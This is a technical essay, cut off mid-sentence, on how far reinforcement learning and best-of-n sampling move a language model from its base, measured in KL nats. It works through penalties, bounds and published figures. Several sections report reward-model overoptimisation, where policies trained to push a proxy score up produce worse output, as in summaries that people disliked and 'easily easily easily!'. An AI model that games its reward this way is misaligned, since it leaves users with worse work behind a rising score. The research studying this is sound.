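# How far reinforcement learning moves a language model from its base, and how far sampling can

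## What does it mean to say a model has moved ten nats from its base?

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could write, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. There are two standard ways to get better responses from a policy. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to change the model's weights so that good responses become more probable. Repeated sampling draws many responses and keeps the best, without changing the weights. Both methods shift the distribution of the final responses away from the model's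 original distribution. Researchers measure the size of that shift as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats.

The base is usually whatever model the optimiser starts from, which may already have been fine-tuned. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the base models were GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on answers written by people. Asked "Why is the sky blue?", a base model might give a muddled answer most of the time, a confident but false one about the sea's reflection fairly often, and a clear account of how air scatters sunlight occasionally.

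The developer wants the clear account more often. The true reward is the quality the developer cares about, and it is expensive to measure because somebody has to read and check each response. So developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Its score is the proxy reward. If the people who made the comparisons favoured long, assured paragraphs, the reward model will probably score such paragraphs highly, including one about the sea's reflection. When developers optimise the language model hard enough against the proxy reward, that reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimisation. To measure both rewards without paying for many human labels, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the human. They treated its score as the true ("gold")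 reward, trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, and recorded both scores while optimising against the proxies.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model of this kind. The training program samples responses to the sky question and thousands of other prompts, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. It then samples again from the changed model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same loop but replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests.

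Best-of-n involves no training. A program draws n responses to the sky question from the base model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The whole procedure is also a policy, because it has its own distribution over responses, and that distribution also lies at some distance from the base model's.

### Counting in nats

Write π for the optimised policy and π₀ for the base. The KL divergence is

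KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ].

A model's distance from its base in nats is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier a response is under the optimised policy than under the base, averaged over the responses the policy produces. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, and ten nats to a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Some responses will have become less likely and contribute negative terms, but the average can never fall below zero. When there are many prompts, the usual figure is also averaged over prompts.

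The essay *six and a half intuitions for kl divergence* includes an interpretation based on evidence, which is perhaps the most useful one here. Suppose you see a single response that is equally likely to have come from the base or the trained policy, and you can compute its probability under both. If it came from the trained policy, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for that which you should expect to gain, on a logarithmic scale. At a tenth of a nat you learn almost nothing, while at ten nats a typical response leaves you with odds of about 22,000 to one that it came from the trained policy.

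Conditioning makes this more concrete. Suppose a filter keeps only responses to the sky question that mention scattering, and the base writes such a response with probability p. Every surviving response is then 1/p times as likely as before, so the log ratio is the same for all of them and the divergence is −log p. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target), OpenAI uses the same case to explain why KL divergence can measure how much optimisation has taken place.

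| Share of base responses the filter keeps | Divergence from the base |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in 22,000 | 10 nats |
| 1 in ten trillion | about 30 nats |

A policy ten nats from its base is as far from it as the output of a filter that keeps one response in 22,000. Each further nat divides the share kept by 2.7, so the step from 10 to 30 nats is much bigger than it sounds.

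Quite different changes in behaviour can all measure ten nats, because the number is an average. For example, a policy is ten nats from the base if it answers exactly as the base does half the time and otherwise draws from a set of responses that the base produces about once in two billion tries. Gao and colleagues report that KL gives clean trends within one method of optimisation, but they think it is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

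### Which way round, and on whose samples

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The convention in this field puts the optimised policy first, so the average runs over what that policy writes. If a policy drops half of the base's responses (by probability) and keeps the rest in proportion, it has moved 0.7 nats by this measure. In the other order, which averages over the base's responses, the divergence is infinite, because half of what the base writes now has probability zero. The usual divergence can therefore stay small even when a policy stops producing many of the base's responses. It becomes large when the policy regularly writes things that the base would hardly ever write, which is presumably what someone worried about strange new outputs would want to measure.

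There is also a practical reason to average over the policy's responses rather than the base's. Nobody can compute the divergence exactly, because it is a sum over infinitely many possible responses. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the standard estimate, which draws responses from the optimised policy, scores each one under both models and averages the log ratios. Samples from the base would be close to useless. If the policy has moved 30 nats by concentrating on a one-in-ten-trillion set of responses, a million base samples will almost certainly contain none of them. A few hundred samples from the policy are enough to measure the distance, even when reaching it by sampling from the base would be infeasible.

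The simple estimate is right on average but noisy, and with few samples it can be negative. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token position, whereas the simple method uses only the sampled token. They tested this on a small model, GPT-2, fine-tuned to write favourable film reviews. Both methods gave an estimate of 6.76 nats, and with a single sample the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. A filter that moved the base model's output by 6.76 nats would keep about one response in 860.

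### Per token and per response

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence for whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each token. A reader who mistakes a published per-token figure for a per-response one, or the reverse, can easily be off by a factor of several hundred.

Suppose the trained model answers the sky question in 600 tokens, and the divergence averages 0.05 nats per token, so a typical token has become about 5 per cent more likely than it was. Over the whole response, the divergence adds up to 30 nats, which corresponds to the filter that keeps one response in ten trillion. A 60-token answer with the same shift per token would have a divergence of 3 nats, which a filter keeping one response in twenty could match. Because divergence accumulates with length, a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before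 answering can end up very far from its base without any single token looking odd. Divergences here are for the whole response unless labelled "per token".

### The penalty, and what it aims at

Many training recipes build the divergence into the objective. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, added a penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from the model it started as. In its general form the objective is to maximise

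J(π) = (average reward of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The coefficient β sets how much extra reward a policy needs to offset each nat of divergence from the base. With β at 0.1, a policy ten nats out beats the base only if its average reward is more than one point higher. The 2019 work allowed either a fixed β or one adjusted during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that the second option also makes runs with different random seeds comparable, because they reach the same KL budget.

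Without the penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or on a handful if there are ties, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. It would answer the sky question with exactly the same paragraph every time. By the conditioning rule, its distance from the base is minus the log of that paragraph's base probability, which could easily be a hundred nats or more for a reasonably long paragraph.

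With the penalty in place the best policy is different, and it has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Take the base probability of each response, multiply it by the exponential of its reward over β, and divide by a constant Z so that everything sums to one. This is the reward-tilted distribution. To see why it is the optimum, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The base probabilities cancel, leaving

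J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximises the objective. A real network may be unable to represent π* exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising the objective then picks the policy closest to π* in KL divergence among those the network can represent.

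Suppose one base response in a hundred explains the sky correctly, and that correct responses earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. With β at 1, the tilted distribution gives correct answers 2.7 per cent of the time, at a divergence of about 0.01 nats. With β at 0.2, the share is 60 per cent and the divergence is 2.1 nats. With β at 0.1, the share is 99.6 per cent and the divergence is just under 4.6 nats, almost exactly the divergence from keeping only the correct answers (−log 0.01). As β shrinks further, the tilted distribution approaches this filtered one.

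The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, and Korbak and colleagues argue for taking the resemblance seriously. Bayesian updating multiplies a prior probability by how well each possibility fits the evidence, then renormalises. In the tilted distribution, the base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) stands in for the evidence, and π* is the posterior. If the reward were the log of the probability that a response is correct, and β were 1, π* would be exactly the base model's distribution given that the response is correct. On this view, penalised training updates the base model's distribution on the information that the response was a good one. A large β means weak evidence and, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts it, a modest update. The algebra is the same for any source of reward and any kind of response. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies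 it to verifiable rewards as well as to human preferences, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to an agent's whole sequence of actions.

The result describes where training would end if it optimized that exact objective and reached the optimum, but training often does neither. Practical algorithms approximate the objective. Gao and colleagues set the explicit penalty to zero in most of their runs, and where they did use one, its effect on the gold reward resembled that of stopping earlier. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not yet explain why reward during RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, as other researchers had found. More recently, the penalty has become less common. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models, omit it, and he notes that the equivalence holds only when the penalty is there. One can still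 measure how far such a model has moved from its base, but it is not moving towards a particular posterior.

### Two questions about the gap

Korbak and colleagues describe fine-tuning and filtering the base model's samples as two ways of approximating a Bayesian posterior. It is harder to move far from the base by filtering, because the divergence of best-of-n sampling grows only with the logarithm of n. By Gao and colleagues' calculation, 1,000 samples reach about 6 nats and 60,000 reach about 10. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true reward began to fall. Other trained policies have gone much further.

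Sampling may be able to replace fine-tuning even though no practical number of draws produces as large a divergence from the base. A policy can drift in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, so matching a trained model's performance may not require matching its divergence.

Whether staying close to the base model keeps harmful responses rare depends on how often the base model produces them and which responses the reward model scores highly. A system that only picks from a modest number of the base model's own responses stays close to a distribution that people have had a chance to examine, whereas a policy 30 nats away may mostly produce responses that nobody would have seen in a trillion samples.

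## How far can best-of-n go on a budget someone would pay for?

You can calculate the divergence of best-of-n from the base by hand, without knowing anything about the model or the reward. Each response the base could give to a prompt has a quantile u, the share of the base's output (by probability) that scores lower. A response at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the base's output. If no two responses tie and each is very improbable, drawing a response from the base amounts to drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1, and best-of-n draws n such numbers and keeps the largest.

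Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, start from the chance that all n numbers fall below u, which is uⁿ. The winner's quantile therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the base's density is 1 everywhere, n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio, the number of times likelier a response has become. With n = 4, a response at the very top becomes four times as likely, a median response half as likely, and a response at u = 0.1 becomes 250 times rarer. The divergence is the average log of this ratio over the winners:

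KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u over the winners) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step holds because the integral of n·uⁿ⁻¹·log u from 0 to 1 is −1/n. As a rough check, OpenAI suggests comparing best-of-n to a filter that keeps exactly the top 1/n of the base model's output. That filter would be log n nats from the base. For large n, the true figure for best-of-n is about a nat lower, because the best sample falls outside the top 1/n in about 37 per cent of batches.

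### From nats to tokens

| Samples per question (n) | Divergence from the base | Tokens generated per 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 2,000 |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 8,000 |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 32,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 500,000 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 30 million |
| 1.3 billion | 20 nats | 660 billion |
| 29 trillion | 30 nats | 15 quadrillion |

Beyond the first couple of nats, reaching a divergence of D takes n ≈ e^(D+1) samples. Doubling the number of samples adds about 0.7 nats, whether from 64 to 128 or from a billion to two billion. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 64 samples cost $0.32 a question, 1,000 cost $5 and 60,000 cost $300. A single answer at 30 nats would cost around $145 billion. These figures exclude the cost of running the reward model on every candidate.

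Even the cheapest entries in the table are a real expense for a service that answers millions of questions. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that best-of-n at least doubles the cost of inference, because the smallest useful n is 2. By the formula, that doubling moves the output only 0.19 nats from the base model.

Most published values of n fall in the first few rows. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browsed the web to answer questions, OpenAI reports a significant gain in human preference from best-of-4, and its best-of-64 version outperformed the one trained by reinforcement learning. Beirami and colleagues treat n below 1,000 as the range of general interest. Gao and colleagues went to 60,000, but they were studying how reward changes with optimisation rather than serving answers to users.

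That kind of measurement also takes fewer samples than it might seem. A researcher can draw one large pool of responses to a prompt and weight each response by the share of all size-n subsets in which it would win. The weighted average of the true reward then estimates what best-of-n would achieve, and the same pool works for every smaller n. Someone who actually wants the best of 60,000 responses has to pay for 60,000 new samples per question. A thousand samples, or about 6 nats, is therefore a fairly generous limit on what someone would pay for.

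### The formula is an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the divergence, and that the actual divergence can be far lower. Many papers had treated the formula as exact.

We can see why by laying the responses end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in order of score, with each response as wide as its base probability. Drawing a response then means picking a random point and returning the response that covers it. The formula measures how far the distribution of the winning point has moved. But the user sees only the response, and a response that covers a wide stretch provides less evidence than the point would about whether any selection took place. Seeing the response instead of the point can only lose evidence, so the divergence between responses is never larger than the divergence between points.

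Their simplest example has two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 4 the true divergence is 0.46 nats, and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 1,000 the true divergence is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91. The true divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, because the good output's probability starts at one half and can at most double.

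Ties in the score have the same effect, and they matter a good deal when the reward is a simple check of correctness. In the earlier case, one base answer in a hundred explains the colour of the sky correctly. If the program chooses at random among correct answers, the divergence with 100 samples is 2.3 nats, where the formula gives 3.6. With 1,000 samples it is 4.6 nats, where the formula gives 5.9, and drawing more samples adds almost nothing. In general, the divergence of best-of-n from the base can't exceed minus the log of the total probability that the base gives to the top-scoring responses.

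How good is the formula for ordinary prose? Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, the error stays below a hundredth of a nat as long as no response is likelier than five in a billion. Their more general bound works out at four times the expected number of identical pairs in the batch, so a developer whose batches hardly ever contain a repeated response can trust the formula, provided the scores do not tie either. Long answers to open questions should usually pass this test. "What is the capital of France?" does not. On that prompt, with Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. (The paper describes its examples as cherry-picked.)

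For such cases they propose an estimator that uses ε, the base probability of the response that best-of-n actually returned. A simple version is

log [ (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε ].

The numerator is the chance that a response with probability ε turns up at least once in n draws, and dividing by ε gives the most that selection could have multiplied its probability. When nε is small this comes to about log n, and when nε is large it comes to −log ε, which is where the divergence levels off. The simple version runs about a nat too high when responses are rare. The full estimator corrects this by averaging it with a term close to the old formula:

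(1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) · log [ (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε ].

The first term dominates for rare responses, giving the old formula, and the second dominates for common ones. In the two-output example at n = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats, much closer than the old formula to the true 0.46. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that on average it never falls below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials are consistent with this. The estimator can also be noisy. One of their artificial cases has five possible outputs, the best of which has a probability of one in 10,000. The divergence is near 1.4 nats at n = 100 and climbs towards 9.2 only once batches are large enough to find that output. Estimates from single batches then vary widely, depending on whether the rare output turned up.

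So where the table is wrong, it overstates how far best-of-n moves from the base model. Published curves of reward against divergence that rely on the formula also overstate the divergence, which makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the win rate, which is how often the best-of-n response scores higher than a single fresh response from the base, counting ties as half. If we draw n + 1 responses from the base and give n of them to best-of-n, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins n times out of n + 1. Ties can only lower this, and in the two-output example the win rate never exceeds 75 per cent. The bound is 80 per cent at n = 4, 98.5 per cent at n = 64 and 99.9 per cent at n = 1,000. The win rate therefore has almost no room to rise after the first few dozen samples, although the score itself may keep rising. The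 win rate is measured with the same reward used to select the responses, so a win rate of 99 per cent is no evidence that people would prefer them.

### Why cleverer selection does not escape

Best-of-n always takes the top scorer, and any other rule for choosing among the same n samples could move at most one nat further from the base model. A rule can only return a response that appeared among the n draws, and a given response appears with probability at most n times its base probability. The divergence therefore cannot exceed log n, and best-of-n already comes within a nat of that.

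The same argument shows roughly how many samples it takes to imitate any particular policy at a distance of D nats. Suppose the policy is typical, meaning that most of its responses have a log ratio near D and so are about e^D times more likely under the policy than under the base. Density ratios average to one over the base's own output, so at most one base response in R can have a ratio above R. A batch much smaller than e^D will therefore almost certainly contain nothing like the target's usual output for a selection rule to pick. With a target at 30 nats and 1,000 samples, the chance that even one sample has a ratio above e²⁵ is less than one in 70 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a two-sided version of this for importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another. For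 a typical target, about e^D samples are both necessary and sufficient. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that such conditions can also be read in reverse, so that a fixed number of samples limits how distant the target may be.

The condition that the target be typical matters. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example equivalent to imitating a long run of tosses of a biased coin with samples from a coin with a different bias. The divergence grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the spread of the log ratio grows only with the square root of that number, so over a long run the log ratio is usually close to its average relative to the size of that average. A long response may well behave similarly, since its log ratio is a sum over tokens, though tokens are not independent. The earlier ten-nat policy, which copies the base half the time and otherwise draws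 from a one-in-two-billion set, is a clear exception. Drawing e¹⁰ samples, or about 22,000, would be far more than needed for the half that copies the base and far too few for the half that draws from the rare set.

KL divergence is still a better guide to the number of samples needed than variance, the more traditional measure. It averages the logarithm of the probability ratios, which keeps a few enormous ratios from dominating the result. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a study of rare-event simulation, takes e^D as the critical sample size, where D is the KL divergence. It includes a case where the divergence is finite but the mean squared error of the estimate is infinite.

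A developer can gain about one more nat by drawing responses one at a time and stopping at the first whose score passes a threshold, instead of drawing a fixed batch. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If a share w of base responses pass, the method needs 1/w draws on average and ends up D = −log w nats from the base, so the average number of draws is exactly e^D. An average of 1,000 draws reaches 6.9 nats, compared with 5.9 for a fixed batch of 1,000. Beirami and colleagues find that the method raises the reward more than best-of-n for the same amount of computing, but gives a lower win rate per nat of divergence.

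### Soft best-of-n

A different kind of rule gives up some reward for finer control over the output distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the response's score and λ is a temperature. A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives a plain draw from the base. For values in between, the output distribution approaches the reward-tilted distribution with β equal to λ as n grows, without any training.

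The paper proves that the divergence between that target and the actual output shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the sky example with λ at 0.1, the bound implies that 1,000 samples bring soft best-of-n within 0.1 nats of the target. That many samples are enough because correct answers make up one per cent of the base's output. At low temperatures, n has to exceed one over the probability of the best response, so if that probability is one in a trillion, the guarantee requires more than a trillion samples and is useless in practice.

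Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that soft best-of-n is never further from the base than its target is. An earlier bound by Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, depends only on n, the temperature and the range of the reward. For the sky example with λ at 0.2 and 1,000 samples, the earlier bound allows up to 4.9 nats, while the newer one limits the output to the target's distance of 2.1 nats. Phan and colleagues also show how to use the selection weights alone to estimate an upper limit on the divergence. On average, this estimate exceeds the target's divergence by less than 0.7 nats.

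Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026), in *ExpBoN*, change the random rule by adding exponentially distributed noise to each scaled score and returning the highest total. The output is then an exact mixture of the tilted target and another distribution, whose share shrinks geometrically as n grows. On a three-output example with ten samples, their rule came about 17 times closer to the target than soft best-of-n did, measured in KL divergence. The share shrinks geometrically because each draw has a fixed chance of counting as a hit, equal to the base's average of exp((r − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest possible score. In the sky example with λ at 0.1, that chance is about one per cent, so 230 samples give a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit. If correct answers were one in ten trillion and λ were small enough to single them out, the same calculation would call for more than ten trillion samples.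 Liu and colleagues confirm that the divergence from the base still cannot exceed log n. When they built the rule into a system where a small model drafts reasoning steps for a larger one to check, it cut estimated computation by between 14 and 45 per cent. That is a useful saving, but too small to cover the roughly 2.7 times as many samples needed to raise the log n limit by one nat.

The main attraction of soft selection may be that it limits the loss in quality when the reward model is poor. Aminian and colleagues had Olmo-2, a one-billion-parameter model, answer prompts from a safety-testing set, and used a language model as judge in place of the true reward. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, but it fell less when answers were picked by weighted random choice.

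Selecting among whole responses gets harder as the responses get longer, whatever the method. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a toy model in which tokens are independent and the reward is the average of per-token scores between 0 and 1. Nearly all long responses then score close to the model's average, so much higher scores are extremely rare. For a 500-token response, the paper's bound implies that raising the reward by 0.05 could take as few as a dozen samples, but raising it by 0.1 takes at least 22,000 for a reasonable chance of success, and raising it by 0.2 takes more than 10¹⁷. Real tokens are not independent and real rewards are not averages, as the paper notes. In the toy model, selecting token by token instead of once at the end avoids the exponential growth in the number of samples, but it requires scoring candidates at every step.

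## How far do policies trained by reinforcement learning go?

Published figures for how far trained policies move from their base vary more than the common rule of thumb of tens of nats implies. For short texts trained against a reward model, the policies people liked were about 10 nats or less from their base. For mathematical solutions of a few thousand tokens, the distance is hundreds of nats. Some of the largest figures are for policies nobody would want to use, and at least one is not a KL divergence in the usual sense.

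### Short texts and learned rewards

The first figures were targets that researchers chose in advance. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters continued passages from books for 24 tokens. The reward model learned from people's choices of the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in another. The targets were 10 nats from the base for happiness and 6 for description. People preferred the trained policy to the base 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for description. Six nats is at the edge of what best-of-n can reach with a practical number of samples, and 10 is well beyond it.

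The researchers kept the policies this close because their labellers judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a policy to write happy text without the penalty, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily!".

In one experiment they used a known sentiment classifier's score as the reward, so they could estimate the best reward possible at a given divergence from the base by drawing many continuations from the base and reweighting them. This worked at small divergences. At larger divergences they could not draw enough samples, although the trained policies kept gaining reward.

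Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To test how far they could optimise against an early version of their reward model, they trained a series of policies with different penalties and asked people to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

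One policy in that series was 250 nats from the base. Over fewer than 48 tokens, that averages more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token was at least 180 times as likely as under the base. Best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples to move as far. Reinforcement learning can push a model this far, but nobody would deploy the result.

The useful limit was much lower. OpenAI reported about 10 nats for tasks such as summarisation, and hoped to go much further with better reward models and training. The limit seems to depend mainly on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, but that the peak moved when they changed the size of the reward model.

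One reason to train further is that reward keeps rising as the policy diverges, though more slowly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. At that rate, a policy that has gained one point of reward at 10 nats would have to reach 40 nats to gain a second.

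Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed the design of Gao and colleagues with Pythia, an open model of 1.4 billion parameters, and answers of up to 256 tokens. They estimated KL by averaging half the square of the log ratio, to avoid the noise and negative values that come from averaging the log ratio itself. The two averages nearly agree while a policy is close to its base, but they differ more further out. For the filter that keeps one response in 22,000, the KL divergence is 10 nats, but the squared version is 50. Most of their runs stayed below a reported KL of 150, which is 25 times the KL of best-of-1,000 but not directly comparable with it.

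A reading of 150 means that the squared log ratio averages 300. The formula Coste and colleagues give could have been applied to whole responses, or to each token with the results added up. In the first case, the average log ratio cannot exceed the square root of 300, so the true divergence is at most 17 nats. In the second, the divergence could be as high as 277 nats for a 256-token answer.

The choice of proxy affected the true reward in these runs. Policies trained against a single reward model tended to overoptimise. Coste and colleagues also tried using the lowest score from five reward models, or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the five. With a small KL penalty, both methods prevented the true reward from declining, even when the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

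### Long answers and checked rewards

Lambert considers the checks used in RLVR much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, so there is no particular reason to expect the true reward to peak near 10 nats. Responses are also much longer, because models trained with RLVR usually write out their reasoning before they answer.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) directly compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained one copy of the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They trained other copies to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems, using Qwen3-32B as the larger model. Then they measured how far each copy's token probabilities had moved from the base model's.

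On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the reinforcement-learning copy had moved 0.084 nats per token, while a copy that imitated solutions written without extended thinking had moved 0.372. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as formatting rules, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283, respectively.

Multiplying the average divergence per token by the length of a response gives the divergence for the whole response, provided that the averages are taken over tokens the trained model generated and hold throughout the response. The lengths below are assumptions.

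| Response length | Reinforcement learning, maths | Imitation, maths | Reinforcement learning, instructions | Imitation, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 42 nats | 186 nats | 9.5 nats | 142 nats |
| 2,000 tokens | 168 nats | 744 nats | 38 nats | 566 nats |
| 8,000 tokens | 672 nats | 2,976 nats | 152 nats | 2,264 nats |

At 0.084 nats per token, a typical token is only about 9 per cent more likely under the policy than under the base. But these differences add up. After about 70 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, the policy is further from the base than best-of-1,000 sampling can get, and the gap keeps growing as the text gets longer.

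The copy trained with reinforcement learning moved less per token than the one trained by imitation, and it also did better. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 60.4 per cent for the base to 87.8 per cent with reinforcement learning and 77.2 per cent with imitation. On IFEval, reinforcement learning left the base's score of 69.2 per cent almost unchanged at 70.0, while imitation lowered it to 41.4. A large divergence evidently does not show that a model has learned more.

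The comparison might come out differently for whole responses. If the reinforcement-learning copy's mathematical solutions were more than 4.4 times as long as the imitating copy's, it would be further from the base in total. This is plausible because the imitating copy learned from solutions without extended thinking, which are presumably short. On IFEval, the reinforcement-learning copy's responses would have to be 15 times as long, which is much less plausible.

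### The figures side by side

| Study | Set-up | Divergence from the base | The policy at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), description | GPT-2 fine-tuned on books; 24 tokens; penalty adjusted to reach a target | 6 nats | People preferred it to the base |
| The same study, happiness | As above | 10 nats | People preferred it to the base |
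| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries; under 48 tokens; penalty varied between runs | 250 nats | Overoptimised |
| OpenAI (2022) | Summarisation and similar tasks | About 10 nats | True reward at its peak |
| Coste and colleagues (2023) | Pythia fine-tuned on demonstrations; up to 256 tokens; penalty from 0 to 0.2 | Mostly below "150", which means at most 17 nats if computed on whole responses | Overoptimised in some runs, sound in others |
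| Huan and colleagues (2025), maths | Qwen3-14B-Base, pretrained only; 2,000 tokens assumed | 168 nats (0.084 per token) | Much more accurate than the base |
| The same study, instructions | As above; 500 tokens assumed | 9.5 nats (0.019 per token) | About as accurate as the base |

"Tens of nats" is therefore too high for the RLHF policies in the table that people are known to have liked, and too low for a model that reasons at length. To match a policy at 10 nats, best-of-n needs about 60 times as many samples as an ordinary budget allows, and a researcher with enough money can draw that many, as Gao and colleagues did. At 168 nats, best-of-n would need about 10⁷³ samples.

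### What sets the distance

Without a penalty, a policy tends to keep moving for as long as training lasts. Gao and colleagues found that its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If a run is at 10 nats after 1,000 steps, it should be near 40 after 2,000 and near 90 after 3,000. Doubling the training steps therefore quadruples the divergence, whereas doubling the samples in best-of-n adds only 0.7 nats. This is the main reason training moves a model so much further than sampling does for the same compute.

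One would expect the divergence to grow with the square of the number of steps if successive updates push the policy in much the same direction. Close to the base, where the divergence is at its minimum, it grows with the square of the displacement. Steady steps in one direction add up, so the displacement is proportional to the number of steps. Updates in random directions would largely cancel out, and the divergence would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

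How fast a policy moves depends on the algorithm and the models. All the RLHF experiments in the table whose set-ups are known used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages each update from moving the policy far from the version that generated the latest samples. This slows the drift from the base but doesn't limit the total distance. In the runs of Gao and colleagues, the larger policy had moved less than the smaller one after the same number of steps. Coste and colleagues doubled the number of steps for their largest reward model because policies improved more slowly against it.

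Over repeated rounds of training, a policy can move further from its starting point than it does in any single round. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. In analysing such schemes, Gao and colleagues assume that the square root of the divergence adds up from round to round. Four rounds of 10 nats each would then leave the policy 160 nats from where it began, but a developer who measured only from the start of the latest round would report 10 nats.

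A penalty can bring the movement to a halt. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the divergence levelled off during training when the penalty was large enough. Where it should level off depends on β and on the spread of the rewards. Suppose that the rewards of the base model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The reward-tilted distribution then has a divergence of

KL = σ² / (2β²).

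Halving β quadruples the distance. With σ at 1, a β of 0.5 gives 2 nats, 0.1 gives 50 and 0.05 gives 200. These last figures are unrealistic, because at a β of 0.05 the average reward would have to be twenty standard deviations above the base's average, and no real reward model gives scores like that. But the formula explains why a β that looks reasonable may hardly restrain the policy.

The value of β also means little without the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* rescaled its rewards to a variance of 1 and used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for their main models, but they shifted the average of their reward model's scores without changing the variance, so we can't tell from these values of β which penalty was stricter.

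Even with the reward and β both fixed, runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. The controller that the 2019 researchers used to hold a run near its target followed a simple rule:

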